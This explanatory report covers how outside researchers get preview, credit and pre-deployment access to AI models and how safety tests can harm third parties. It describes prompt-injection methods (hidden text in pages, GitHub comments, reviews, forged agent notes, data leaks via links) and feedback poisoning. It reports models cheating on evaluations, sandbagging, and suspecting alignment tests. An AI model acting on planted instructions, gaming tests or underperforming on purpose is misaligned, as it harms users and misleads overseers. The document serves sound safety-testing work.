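# Preview and Research Access to AI Models for Safety Testing

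## How safety tests can harm other people, and where else they can be run

AI companies let some outsiders test their models away from ordinary users. A company may open a preview of a feature before its general release, give researchers free credits, let a named organisation examine an unreleased model, bring evaluators into its offices, or publish a model as a file that anyone can download and run. Government institutes, universities, specialist firms and independent researchers use this access to look for a model's dangerous abilities and for gaps in its protections. One reason to keep this work apart from the public service is that a test can harm people who never agreed to take part.

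Much safety testing is red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm so that someone can find and fix the weakness. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) gives a working definition of it as structured testing, typically in a controlled environment and with the developer's collaboration. Many people also test services that anyone can sign up for, without a controlled environment and without telling the provider.

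### The model and the product around it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction or generation, and a system as one or more models together with the other components that make them usable. For example, an assistant that reads a user's email and browses the web for her is a system built around a model.

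A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they store what the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the provider. Developers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints. A snapshot is a dated version of the model that a provider serves under a fixed name and says it will not change. A tester might receive a checkpoint as a file, but a snapshot usually stays on the provider's machines and the tester only sends it requests.

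Besides its weights, the email assistant has standing instructions from the provider, a connection to the mailbox, a browser, a memory of past conversations, and perhaps a router that picks which of several models will answer. Its safeguards include training to refuse some requests, filters and classifiers on inputs and outputs, monitors, and blocks on certain actions, such as sending mail without the user's approval. All of this together is the production system, which is what people use.

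A tester often replaces most of it with a harness, the software around a model in a test: its prompts, tools, memory, retries and control loop. The choice of harness changes results. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) explains that a model may finish a long task in a harness that preserves state and retries failed actions, but never complete it in a simpler one.

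To test an AI assistant, a tester can paste a made-up email into a prompt and see whether the bare model obeys a command hidden in it, which affects nobody else. Or she can send a real email to a real mailbox and watch what the finished product does with access to a browser and an address book. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* criticises current practice for focusing too narrowly on models and neglecting how weaknesses show up in production systems. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, likewise urges evaluators to test the whole application under realistic conditions. This is sound advice for getting valid results, but it pushes testers towards the setting where a mistake can affect the most people.

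### How a test reaches other people

An assistant receives its user's instructions and the contents of her email in the same stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. An attacker can therefore plant instructions in material that the assistant will later read, a technique called indirect prompt injection. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists web pages, emails, documents, database records, and replies from other software as places where such text can sit. To test whether the browsing assistant would follow planted instructions, a tester has to put them where the assistant will find them, and on the open web other people's assistants can find them too. *An Early Categorization of Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (2024) left these attacks untested for that reason. Direct prompts can run in a sandbox, but a passive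 injection would mean leaving malicious or inaccurate content on a web page for an extended time.

Early in 2026, Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, published a false ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs on his own website, with himself at the top. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google were repeating it to anyone who asked, he told Scientific American in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. During the interview, the host searched for a second hoax of his, about traffic officers who hula-hoop, and Google's AI summary gave her the names of two invented officers. Germain had deliberately picked silly subjects and had permission from the real reporters he listed, so he did almost no harm. The claim's persistence is more worrying. A Business Insider reporter tried to displace him with a rival hoax and failed, and Germain thinks his own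 BBC article helped keep him on top because it repeated the claim while saying it was false.

Tests aimed at software agents also leave material behind in public places. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, scanned 142.7 million issues, comments and proposed code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. They searched for text that GitHub hides from people but that an AI agent receives in full, and found 43 attacks on other parties' agents. Some of these look like security research. Six send data to request-capture services, which researchers favour for proving that a planted command ran, and several target projects that pay for reports of security flaws. Nakibly and Babo still count them as attacks, because such a service can receive real secrets and the victim cannot tell a successful probe from a theft. They excluded 11 declared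 tests, which had to be incapable of harm and show that they were tests, for instance by pointing the agent at an address that cannot receive data or by asking it to print a test marker. Text that merely claimed to be a test did not qualify if it also asked the agent to run commands, because "an unverifiable claim of testing costs an attacker nothing". On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still in place, the oldest of them from December 2025.

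A stray planted instruction does little damage per reading. Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, confirmed 15,387 instructions aimed at AI systems in web pages and server responses. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, compliance peaked at 8%, for smaller models that read a page as plain text, and fell to roughly 1% or less when the model could see the page's structure. Nakibly and Babo replayed their 43 attacks against five models. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them, but no model did so once the hidden comments were stripped out. However, a tester who plants text in public can't choose how many assistants read it or which ones, and the cheapest models seem the most likely to obey.

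A shared document, calendar or team memory does the same thing on a smaller scale, since a colleague's assistant may later read whatever one person's test writes there. Some software projects coordinate their agents through a shared record that anyone can write to. In one project that Nakibly and Babo describe, AI workers claim a job by posting a hidden note in a public thread, wait eight seconds and read the thread again; the earliest claim wins. Anyone who can comment can post the same note, so an outsider testing this might take a job away from a real worker. In ten projects, the hidden notes record information such as an approval or a bypassed check. Whether a forged note would work depends on whether the software that reads it checks who wrote it; Nakibly and Babo did not audit this.

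Tests can also affect other people through feedback, though more slowly. Providers periodically retrain models on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, so a tester's rating can shape answers for everyone. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, turned this into an attack. The attacker tells the model to flip a coin and reply with either a true sentence or a false one, then upvotes the false one whenever it comes up. The researchers trained a small open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) on 2,000 pieces of feedback, a tenth of them poisoned. On multiple-choice questions about imaginary things, such as an animal called the wag, the model picked the false claim 51% of the time, up from 5% before the training. When the attacker also added the target question to the prompt, the figure was 65%.

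The number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share. In an experiment with fake financial news, about a hundred poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones still led the model to give the false answer 73% of the time, compared with 34% without poisoning. Poisoning had much less effect on free-form answers. When half of a set of 10,000 ratings was poisoned, the model volunteered the false claim in only 16% of its answers, although it picked up a habit of writing insecure code far more easily. The researchers trained these models themselves, and a commercial provider may well filter the feedback it trains on. A red-teamer who upvotes a dozen bad answers probably does no harm, but she also gains nothing by it.

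Harm to shared capacity and private data is less well documented. An automated search for weaknesses can send many thousands of prompts, and an agent stuck in a loop can run for hours, on machines that other customers are using. A successful test for data leaks gives the tester a stranger's information, and even the tester's own mailbox contains messages that other people wrote. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) shows one way to handle both concerns on a live service. The researchers created dedicated test accounts on the production services, filled their test messages with public collections such as the Enron emails, touched no other user's account, and state that they caused no disruption to the providers or to other users. This is their own account, but the precautions take little effort to copy.

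An agent's actions during a test can also harm other people. Singapore AISI notes that where a chatbot might invent a refund policy, an agent might process the wrong refund, falsely claim to have taken an action, or exceed its authority. Suppose a tester emails an assistant a hidden instruction to forward the latest invoice to an address she made up. If the assistant complies and the address happens to belong to someone, a stranger receives the invoice. The assistant might instead fail in a way she wasn't testing for, such as by cancelling a meeting or submitting an order. Singapore AISI therefore wants the test environment isolated enough that tests do not affect live systems or connected services in unanticipated ways.

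### Tests that stay with the tester

Many questions can be tested without exposing other people to harm. A tester can hardly hurt anyone by typing prompts into her own session if it has no connected tools or shared memory, she gives no ratings, and the conversation is excluded from training. The worst outcome is usually objectionable text on her own screen. The remaining risk is that the text is dangerous in itself and she passes it on.

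Testers can also keep planted text away from other people by building the test environment themselves. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) ran every attack in simulated environments with fictional people, organisations and records, but accessed the models through their providers' ordinary commercial interfaces. *AgentVigil* (2025) used a local copy of a shopping website, for ethical reasons. The researchers used a regular customer account to post a product review containing hidden instructions, and a shopping agent that read the reviews followed the instructions to a web address the attacker had chosen. On a real shopping website, any customer's agent could have read that review.

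Isolating a test makes it somewhat less realistic, so a few researchers have isolated theirs only partly. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024) put 50 dummy pages with fictitious cameras, books and news on one web domain, then asked two live AI search engines, Bing Copilot and Perplexity, to recommend products from that domain. The pages ranked too low for an ordinary search to return them, so real shoppers were unlikely to see them. Real shoppers are also unlikely to ask for products from a specific domain, and the paper acknowledges that this may bias the result. The method seems reasonable for studying whether hidden text can influence a recommendation at all, but it would be a poor way to estimate how often shoppers are misled.

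### Who bears the risk

Safety tests can harm other users of the service through shared memory, feedback, lost capacity and leaked data. Restricted access protects these users best because they are not on the system being tested. The protection depends on how well that system is separated from the one they use. Testing a preview that thousands of customers have switched on can harm them in the same ways as testing the live service.

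Restricting who may use a model does not by itself protect third parties on the internet, such as the shopkeeper, the volunteer who maintains some code, or the owner of the mistyped address, because an unreleased model with a working browser reaches the same internet as a released one. Limits on the model's network access and tools do protect them. The provider's permission to test does not extend to third parties' systems either. HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, publishes wording for a safe harbour, a provider's promise not to suspend or sue researchers who test in good faith. Under that wording, the provider cannot authorise research on anyone else's systems, and third parties are not bound by the promise. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) bases its notion of good faith on a US Department of Justice definition, which requires researchers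 to work in a manner designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public.

Safety tests can harm the public if a dangerous finding gets out. *An Early Categorization of Prompt Injection Attacks* acknowledges that explaining a method in detail can also teach people to use it, but justifies including its examples because anyone could already find them with a simple search. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* releases templates but no ready-made attacks on the products it tested. Restricted access helps by limiting how many people learn of a finding. But it can also make a leak more harmful, because a tester with privileged access may learn things that outsiders could not have found by searching. If the flaw is in downloadable weights, the provider cannot fix the copies people already have.

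### The places a test can run

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) lists the choice of which models and systems testers may access as one of the main design decisions in a red-teaming exercise. That choice also largely determines which other people the tests could harm.

| Where the test runs | Who controls it | Whom a mistake could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Public preview: a model or feature on offer before general release | The provider | Other preview users; third parties, if the product can browse or act |
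| Researcher programme: credits or other support, on application | The provider runs the model, the tester runs the harness | The same people as on the live service, where the credits buy ordinary access |
| Pre-deployment access: an unreleased model, for a named tester | The provider, within an agreement | Few or no other users; third parties, if the tools reach the internet; the public, if findings leak |
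| Embedded assessment: an outside evaluation inside the provider's premises and systems | The provider, within agreed limits | The provider's own staff and data; third parties, if the network is open; the public, if findings leak |
| Local weights or frozen version | The tester, for weights on her own machines; the provider, for a snapshot it hosts | Nobody else, if the weights run offline; third parties, if the harness is connected; the public, if findings leak |
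| Live service | The provider | Other users, third parties and the public |

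## Deciding how much access a test needs

A tester needs to decide what she wants to be able to claim before she can choose among these kinds of access. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to settle why they are testing and what they are measuring before they pick a test. The purpose shapes every later decision, and the definition of what is being measured limits what the results can support. The same two answers determine what access a tester needs. For example, testing whether a model can help someone break into a company's network requires a version that won't refuse, while testing whether the product prevents that use requires the same refusals, filters and monitors that customers encounter.

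### What the test is meant to establish

OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluations, published in May 2026, sorts claims into three kinds. A capability claim is about whether a model can plausibly do something. A safeguard claim is about how well particular protections withstand particular attacks. A comparison claim is about how several models perform under equivalent conditions.

In a footnote, OpenAI leaves open how outsiders should test a model's tendencies (what it is inclined to do, such as deceive its users, rather than what it can do). The International Network's guidance does not cover tendencies either, so testers who study deception have the least established practice to draw on.

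Flaws in a finished product span all of these categories. An assistant that forwards an invoice to a stranger may have working filters and a well-behaved model but no confirmation step.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) uses three terms for how far a tester can see into a model. The terms come from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024).

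With black-box access, the tester sends inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as log-probabilities (how likely each possible next piece of text was). It can also include fine-tuning (training the model further on the tester's own examples). White-box access opens up the rest: the activations (the numbers the network computes while processing text), the gradients (how the output would shift if each weight changed slightly), and fine-tuning towards any objective the tester chooses.

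Researchers define the classes of access differently. Charnock and colleagues count both reasoning traces, the intermediate text a model writes on the way to an answer, and helpful-only models, which will answer any request, as black-box access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call reasoning traces grey-box. They place helpful-only models and custom fine-tuning in a separate class, "outside-the-box" access, together with source code, training details and company documents. A tester who asks for "grey-box access" might therefore get reasoning traces from one company and fine-tuning from another, so it is better to list the specific items she needs.

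### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues define levels that combine model access, information and time, any of which a tester can run short of. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When they suggest it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box queries before release, checkpoints, a helpful-only version, reasoning traces, and a way to switch classifiers off | Standing instructions and tools; topics covered in training; how the filters work and perform; the company's assertions about its own tests | At least 20 business days | A minor update, or a new model that poses low systemic risk |
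| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning on the tester's data, control over how the model picks its words, log-probabilities, and the classifiers' responses | Adds configurations for tools and data connections, and a detailed account of the company's test methods | At least 20 business days | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients, fine-tuning with a custom objective, and direct access to the classifiers | Adds a breakdown of the training data, the design of the agent software, full internal test reports, and filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | A step change in capability where the release decision depends on the result, or where privacy-preserving tools make white-box access safe |

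In their view, the three levels correspond to three standards in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for the leading companies today. They argue that it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and that companies can handle the remaining risks with existing tools, such as non-disclosure agreements and interfaces that keep the weights on the companies' own servers. As precedents, companies have at various times offered log-probabilities and fine-tuning on custom data, and OpenAI and Anthropic have shown classifier scores to the British and American government institutes.

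This is a reasonable case that AL2 is feasible, but its parts mostly rest on different examples, and testers should expect less than AL2. The evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had access for a week or less, which falls short of even AL1. Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given outsiders access for more than 20 business days.

The levels also describe tests for dangerous capabilities, and other tests may need an unusual mix of access. Charnock and colleagues suggest choosing items from their list to suit the test. Some items partly make up for others. For example, log-probabilities give a steadier estimate from fewer samples, which helps when time is short. But even thorough documentation doesn't make a hidden backdoor easy to find from the outside.

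### Matching the access to the claim

A refusal hides what a model can do, so a capability test may need a helpful-only model or one with reduced safeguards. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompting misses, so it gives a more reliable upper bound on what the model can do. A tester needs neither if the ordinary model already performs the dangerous task. The deeper access matters when the model fails and someone wants to use that failure as evidence that it lacks the ability.

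Extensive access doesn't remove every source of error. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint, a version METR calls "railfree", raw reasoning traces, a guide to setting up the harness, and answers to a questionnaire. METR wanted to estimate how long a software task, measured in human working time, the model can complete half the time. The model cheated often, for instance by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted those attempts as failures and above 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers neither figure robust.

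Safeguard tests need the released configuration. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build these models, suggests giving adversarial testers a model with representative safeguards, a list of known weaknesses so that they don't repeat old work, and a clear statement of what the rules forbid. Getting the right configuration can be difficult. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that testers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) needed six hours to find an attack pattern that made GPT-5.5 produce prohibited content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the protections, but a configuration problem kept UK AISI from checking the final version, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* also reports.

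More access can spoil a safeguard test. Some protections work on accounts rather than single prompts, for example by detecting a harmful project split into innocent-looking pieces across several accounts. Brundage and colleagues point out that special treatment undermines tests of such protections. If a provider exempts a tester's account from monitoring, she can't test the monitoring. Access to classifier scores causes a milder problem. The scores help a tester find gaps faster, but ordinary attackers don't see them, so a bypass found this way proves that a gap exists but gives little idea of how soon an outsider would find it.

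When testers compare models, equal conditions matter more than depth of access, and black-box access is usually enough. OpenAI recommends fixing the tasks, scoring and budget, and using either one shared harness or a set of standard ones chosen in advance, since the harness affects scores. The safeguards should match as well, because a tester who compares one company's helpful-only model with another's public release will mostly measure refusals. The model versions also need to stay the same throughout the test. Brundage and colleagues describe providers that update a model in the middle of an evaluation, or swap in a weaker one under heavy load without telling anyone. A dated snapshot helps, although the tester still relies on the provider to serve that version.

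Tendencies are the hardest to measure, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test (evaluation awareness) or deliberately underperform (sandbagging). Evaluators usually look for signs of both in the model's reasoning traces. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR judge sandbagging unlikely and caught many cases of cheating.

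In a more ambiguous case from OpenAI's playbook, Apollo Research, a non-profit that looks for scheming in AI models, gave GPT-5.5 reason to believe that high scores might block its deployment or cause its developers to remove knowledge from it. The model still answered almost everything correctly, but its traces showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of those samples, compared with none in the control condition. Without the traces, the near-perfect scores would have looked purely reassuring.

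Reasoning traces help only if the model reasons about what it is doing. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team trained five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. A blue team had 160 person-hours to identify those two. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple detectors that read a model's activations. It classified one of the five models correctly and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. The probes did better than the black-box methods, but odd habits the red team had planted, such as double negatives, set off false alarms.

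In a second phase, the blue team could also train the models. Training on a single correct answer from the test restored full performance in both sandbagging models, but it sometimes raised a harmless model's score too, and the blue team still got only two out of five right. This hardly matters for a capability claim, because the tester wants the restored score and doesn't have to decide whether the model was holding back. Accusing a model of sandbagging requires stronger evidence than anyone in the contest had.

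The contest may exaggerate how hard it is to detect underperformance, because the red team trained it in directly and the models had no plan that their reasoning could reveal. It may also understate the difficulty, because models locked with a password may be easier to unlock than models that underperform strategically. For most tests of deception, it seems best to request reasoning traces first and add fine-tuning access where a low score would clear a model for release.

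Testers need the full product to find its flaws. The scale from black-box to white-box access is little help here because it measures only how far into the model a tester can see. An ordinary customer account can be more useful for finding these flaws than a copy of the weights.

### A worked case: text on a web page

Suppose someone asks whether text on a web page can make a browsing assistant disclose its user's data. The question contains at least four claims, and testing each one requires different access.

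One claim is that the model can follow instructions planted in a page and put private data where an attacker can read it. Ordinary black-box access is enough to start testing this. The tester pastes a made-up page and an invented user's home address into the prompt, and gives the model a pretend link-opening tool that only records what the model tried to open. If the model puts the address into a link, the claim holds and she needs no deeper access. If it never does, she knows only that these wordings failed. A version with less safety training would help her tell whether the model is unable to do this or is resisting, but that is a lot to request for this question. A successful attack would not show that the product is vulnerable, because pasted text lacks the page's structure. In the trials by Khodayari and colleagues, models obeyed planted text far less often when they were given that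 structure.

To find out whether the safeguards stop the attack, the tester needs the provider's filters, instructions and permission checks in their released settings. The least risky arrangement is a test copy that the provider runs in that configuration, with invented data and no live connections. She doesn't need design details for the filter that screens outside content, which Charnock and colleagues reserve for AL3. They are worth requesting if other people will rely on a negative result, because she could then target the filter's weak points. A blocked attack does not show that a more persistent attacker would fail, or that the safeguards will still block it after the next update.

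A clean result might also occur because the model noticed the invented names and the pretend tool, took the page for a test, and behaved better than it would with a real user. To check this, the tester needs the reasoning traces from the runs she has already done, which adds no risk for third parties because nothing leaves the simulation. She can count how often the model remarks on being tested and compare crude pages with realistic ones. This evidence is limited, since the model may notice a test without mentioning it, and even a model that often mentions the test might not have leaked the address otherwise.

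The last claim, that the product actually sends a user's data out, can only be tested on the product itself. The tester opens a fresh account, fills it with invented data, puts the page on a site that she controls and search engines don't list, and directs any leak to her own server. Any customer has this much access, but of the four tests this one comes closest to affecting other people, so it makes sense to run it last, with the few wordings that worked in simulation. A leak proves that this version leaked from this account, but not whether the model, a filter or a missing confirmation step was at fault, or how often real users would come across such a page. If nothing leaks, she can't tell which layer stopped the attack.

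### What deeper access costs

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for any informative audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system and avoids some of the risks of stronger access. Casper and colleagues' title states that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. They can both be right, because a successful attack counts as evidence even if no one can explain it, while a failed attack is only as informative as the methods used. A sensible rule is to use the least access at which a negative result would still be informative.

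The Frontier Model Forum also favours giving assessors only the minimum information necessary. Its members own the secrets, so they have an interest in reading "necessary" narrowly, but deeper access does carry real risks. Charnock and colleagues note that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to assist a cyberattack, and that log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design. A tester's records of successful fine-tuning and classifier bypasses would help attackers if they leaked. Deeper access also takes up staff time at the company, so the company has a reason to keep the test short.

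Access can also make the tester less independent, and METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is an example. METR's own measurements were unreliable, so it relied on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR reports that the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not lead METR to change any conclusions. METR could freely publish anything that depended only on public information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that drew on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

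## Using public previews and researcher programmes

METR could examine GPT-5.6 Sol closely because it had an agreement with OpenAI. Most testers have no such agreement, but they can buy ordinary access, apply for free credits, or try a model that a company offers as a preview. Those who work in computer security can also apply to use a model that refuses fewer requests. None of these routes provides a separate copy of the service for testing, and permission to attack the model itself is rare.

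### Free credits

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program gives successful applicants up to $1,000 in credits for its API, the interface through which other software sends requests to a model. They can spend the credits on any of OpenAI's publicly available models for 12 months. OpenAI reviews applications in March, June, September and December. According to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, applicants need an active affiliation with a university, another research organisation or a nonprofit that does research, and the credits arrive about four to six weeks after a review ends. Someone who applies in April may therefore wait until August for credits.

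Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program also usually gives $1,000 in credits, for work on safety and alignment topics it considers a high priority. According to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026), staff review applications on the first Monday of each month. The credits can be used for the standard models through the API, but not in the Claude app. The programme doesn't offer non-public models or fine-tuning. Anthropic receives thousands of applications a month and doesn't reply to unsuccessful ones.

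The number of runs that $1,000 in credits will pay for depends on the test. The credits don't cover Anthropic's restricted model Mythos 5.2, but its price is a useful example. It costs $8 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that the model reads and $40 per million that it writes. A test that pastes in a 2,000-token web page and gets a 500-token answer would cost less than four cents, so the grant would pay for nearly 28,000 of them. An agent that reads a million tokens and writes 50,000 during a long task would cost $10 a run, so the grant would pay for about a hundred runs. If the agent fails dangerously in 1% of runs, there is more than a one-in-three chance that none of those hundred runs will show the failure.

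Both programmes pay for the same service everyone else uses. This helps because testers study the models developers build on, with their usual safeguards. But a tester's mistakes can affect the same people as any other customer's, and a result from the API may not hold for the chat app, which has its own instructions and tools.

In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a Safety Fellowship for outside researchers, which runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows receive a monthly stipend, computing support, API credits and an OpenAI mentor, but no access to OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI expects each fellow to produce something substantial, such as a paper, a benchmark or a dataset. For a red-teamer, the mentor may be more useful than the credits, because she can ask the mentor whether a planned test is acceptable. Applications closed on 3 May, and OpenAI describes the fellowship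 as a pilot, so there may not be a second round.

### Permission to break the rules

The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) that took effect on 20 November prohibits "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards", but doesn't define "unsolicited". OpenAI's Researcher Access Program invites proposals on how people could misuse its systems and on which red-teaming approaches would help developers. It would be unwise to rely on the argument that a grant for such a proposal amounts to an invitation to test, because OpenAI tells applicants that its usage policies still bind them. The policies let OpenAI grant exceptions to specific partners, case by case and sometimes under written terms. The safest course for a grant applicant is to describe the planned attacks in the application and ask for a written answer about them.

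OpenAI allows "model evaluation and benchmarking", but says so in a passage about using its models to train competing ones. The permission clearly covers scoring a model's answers to exam questions, but it is much less clear whether it covers trying to defeat the filters. The same passage forbids getting round safeguards to extract "protected reasoning", so a tester who studies deception isn't allowed to trick the model into revealing reasoning traces that OpenAI hides.

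Anthropic's *Usage Policy* similarly bans bypassing the guardrails in its products without prior authorisation, for example by jailbreaking (wording a request so that the model drops its refusals) or prompt injection. It also bans creating several accounts to get around guardrails, so researchers need authorisation to test whether Anthropic notices a harmful project split across accounts. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the user or slow, suspend or end her access. Running into a filter isn't in itself a violation. Researchers with free credits get no special treatment, and Anthropic acts against any organisation whose prompts break the rules too often.

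Anthropic suggests two alternatives for researchers who need to break these rules. Those who already work closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to start an internal approval process, and if approved, Anthropic labels their account as exempt. Those who study jailbreaks can apply to the company's bug bounty, which rewards jailbreaks under its own rules. The employee route suits a wider range of research but is only open to people with the right contact. A doctoral student who knows no one at Anthropic is left with the bounty, even if she wants to measure how often an attack works rather than earn a reward for finding one.

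Plenty of safety research needs no exemption. A tester can use ordinary prompts to measure whether a model flatters its users, treats groups of people differently, or gives worse answers when a question contains typing errors. The made-up web page from the worked case above is harder to classify. It is a prompt injection, and the tester hopes it will work, but the home address in it is invented and nothing leaves her simulation. Anthropic's ban targets instructions that make the model produce harmful output, and it is debatable whether leaking a fictional address counts. Emailing Anthropic to ask first is much less trouble than losing the account halfway through a study.

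### Public previews

Previews usually come with fewer guarantees than released models. In the documentation for its Gemini models, as it stood in July 2026, Google distinguishes four kinds of model name:

- A stable name points to one specific model, which "usually" doesn't change.
- A preview may have tighter limits on how many requests a customer can send, and Google gives at least two weeks' notice before it withdraws one.
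- An experimental model also has tighter limits. Google promises no notice for these and warns that their availability may change.
- A "latest" name points to the newest release of a model, whichever kind that is. Google swaps the model behind the name with each new release and emails customers two weeks ahead.

Two weeks is short for research, and a tester who needs a month to run an experiment and another to check it can lose the model in between. Google's *antigravity-preview-05-2026*, an agent that runs code and browses the web, had a shutdown date of 5 October 2026, five months after the month in its name. Google had already shut down the previews of Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite by July. A dated name lets the tester record which preview she used, so she should avoid names that use "latest". A preview may also change before it is withdrawn, since Google describes only its stable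 models as usually unchanging.

The terms of a preview can also limit what a tester may publish. Under the April version of Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* (2026), which has since been replaced, cloud customers could use preview products only for evaluation and testing, and needed Google's written permission to disclose output to third parties, including by quoting a model's harmful answer in a paper. Google exempted some models from both rules when customers used them through its enterprise API, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. For Co-Scientist, a research agent, customers needed Google's written agreement, which could be an email, before publishing work based on it. It makes sense to read the current terms for the exact product before running a test, because Google could refuse permission to publish the results.

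How a tester's data is used depends mostly on whether the tester pays. As of April 2025, Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* let the company use prompts and responses from unpaid services to improve its products, and human reviewers could read them. In a 2024 version, Google promised not to use prompts from paid services this way and extended the same protection to free use in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. A tester with a stock of attack prompts has good reason to pay, to keep the prompts private and out of the training of later models.

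The 2024 terms also banned production use of anything labelled "Preview", but by July 2026 Google's documentation allowed it. Businesses can therefore run their own products on a preview, and their customers may not know. Some previews can also take actions, such as Google's Computer Use preview, which can click and type on websites. A risky test is no safer on a preview of this sort than on the finished product. The main advantage of testing during the preview is that the developer may fix a reported fault before most people get the model.

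OpenAI and Anthropic have also used "preview" in the names of models that are closed to the public. OpenAI offers *gpt-5.5-cyber-preview*, a model for computer security, only to customers whose access it has already approved. In November 2026 OpenAI was telling these customers that it would remove the model from the API on 1 February 2027. Anthropic's best-known preview, Claude Mythos Preview, was restricted from the start.

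### Less restricted models for vetted defenders

A model that can find flaws in software helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them. Blocking this work for everyone would block the defenders too, so OpenAI and Anthropic now check who is asking. Anthropic was already doing this on a small scale in May 2025, when it exempted some users from the restrictions of certain classifiers after manually vetting their organisations' legitimacy, policy compliance and information security.

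Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published in April, reports that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. The project was for people who secure software, but Anthropic named "safety testers" among the groups it intended to prioritise in later expansions.

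In October 2026 Anthropic replaced this arrangement with three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the entry rules as of early December:

- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming reported flaws. Individuals can apply, including independent researchers, with a government photo ID and possibly a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
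- Red Team Access covers authorised break-in tests and the development of attack tools. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 people, and they need evidence such as a testing accreditation or public credit for a flaw they reported. The target is two weeks, but reviews are taking longer because of high demand.
- Specialized Access covers authorised attacks on systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government, sets no target date and allows up to 25 people. Members of Project Glasswing move to this tier.

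OpenAI's scheme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on some general models for verified defensive work. Individuals need a paid plan, a physical security key and an identity check to use it. Daybreak Red adds models specialised for computer security, and only approved businesses can apply. Even with access to Red, a business needs further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber. In September, TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* reported that OpenAI had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces, and described Red as having "almost no safeguards". OpenAI says that Daybreak doesn't remove all safeguards or refusals.

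Neither scheme grants permission to test the safety of the model itself. Both cover work on systems that the user owns or has authority to test, which excludes the provider's filters. A security team could, for example, use Mythos to attack its employer's network. Anthropic adjusts only its cyber safeguards for members and applies its Usage Policy in full, including the ban on unauthorised jailbreaking. OpenAI's usage policies also still apply.

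It is less clear whether testers may use these programmes to measure what a model can do. A tester could build a small network on her own machines and see whether the less restricted model can break in. She owns the network, and Daybreak Red explicitly covers "controlled vulnerability research". However, both companies admit people to do security work, so a tester who mainly wants to evaluate the model should say so in her application. Anthropic also warns that approved users may run into refusals and blocks on permitted work, so a failed break-in could be due to a remaining safeguard rather than a lack of ability.

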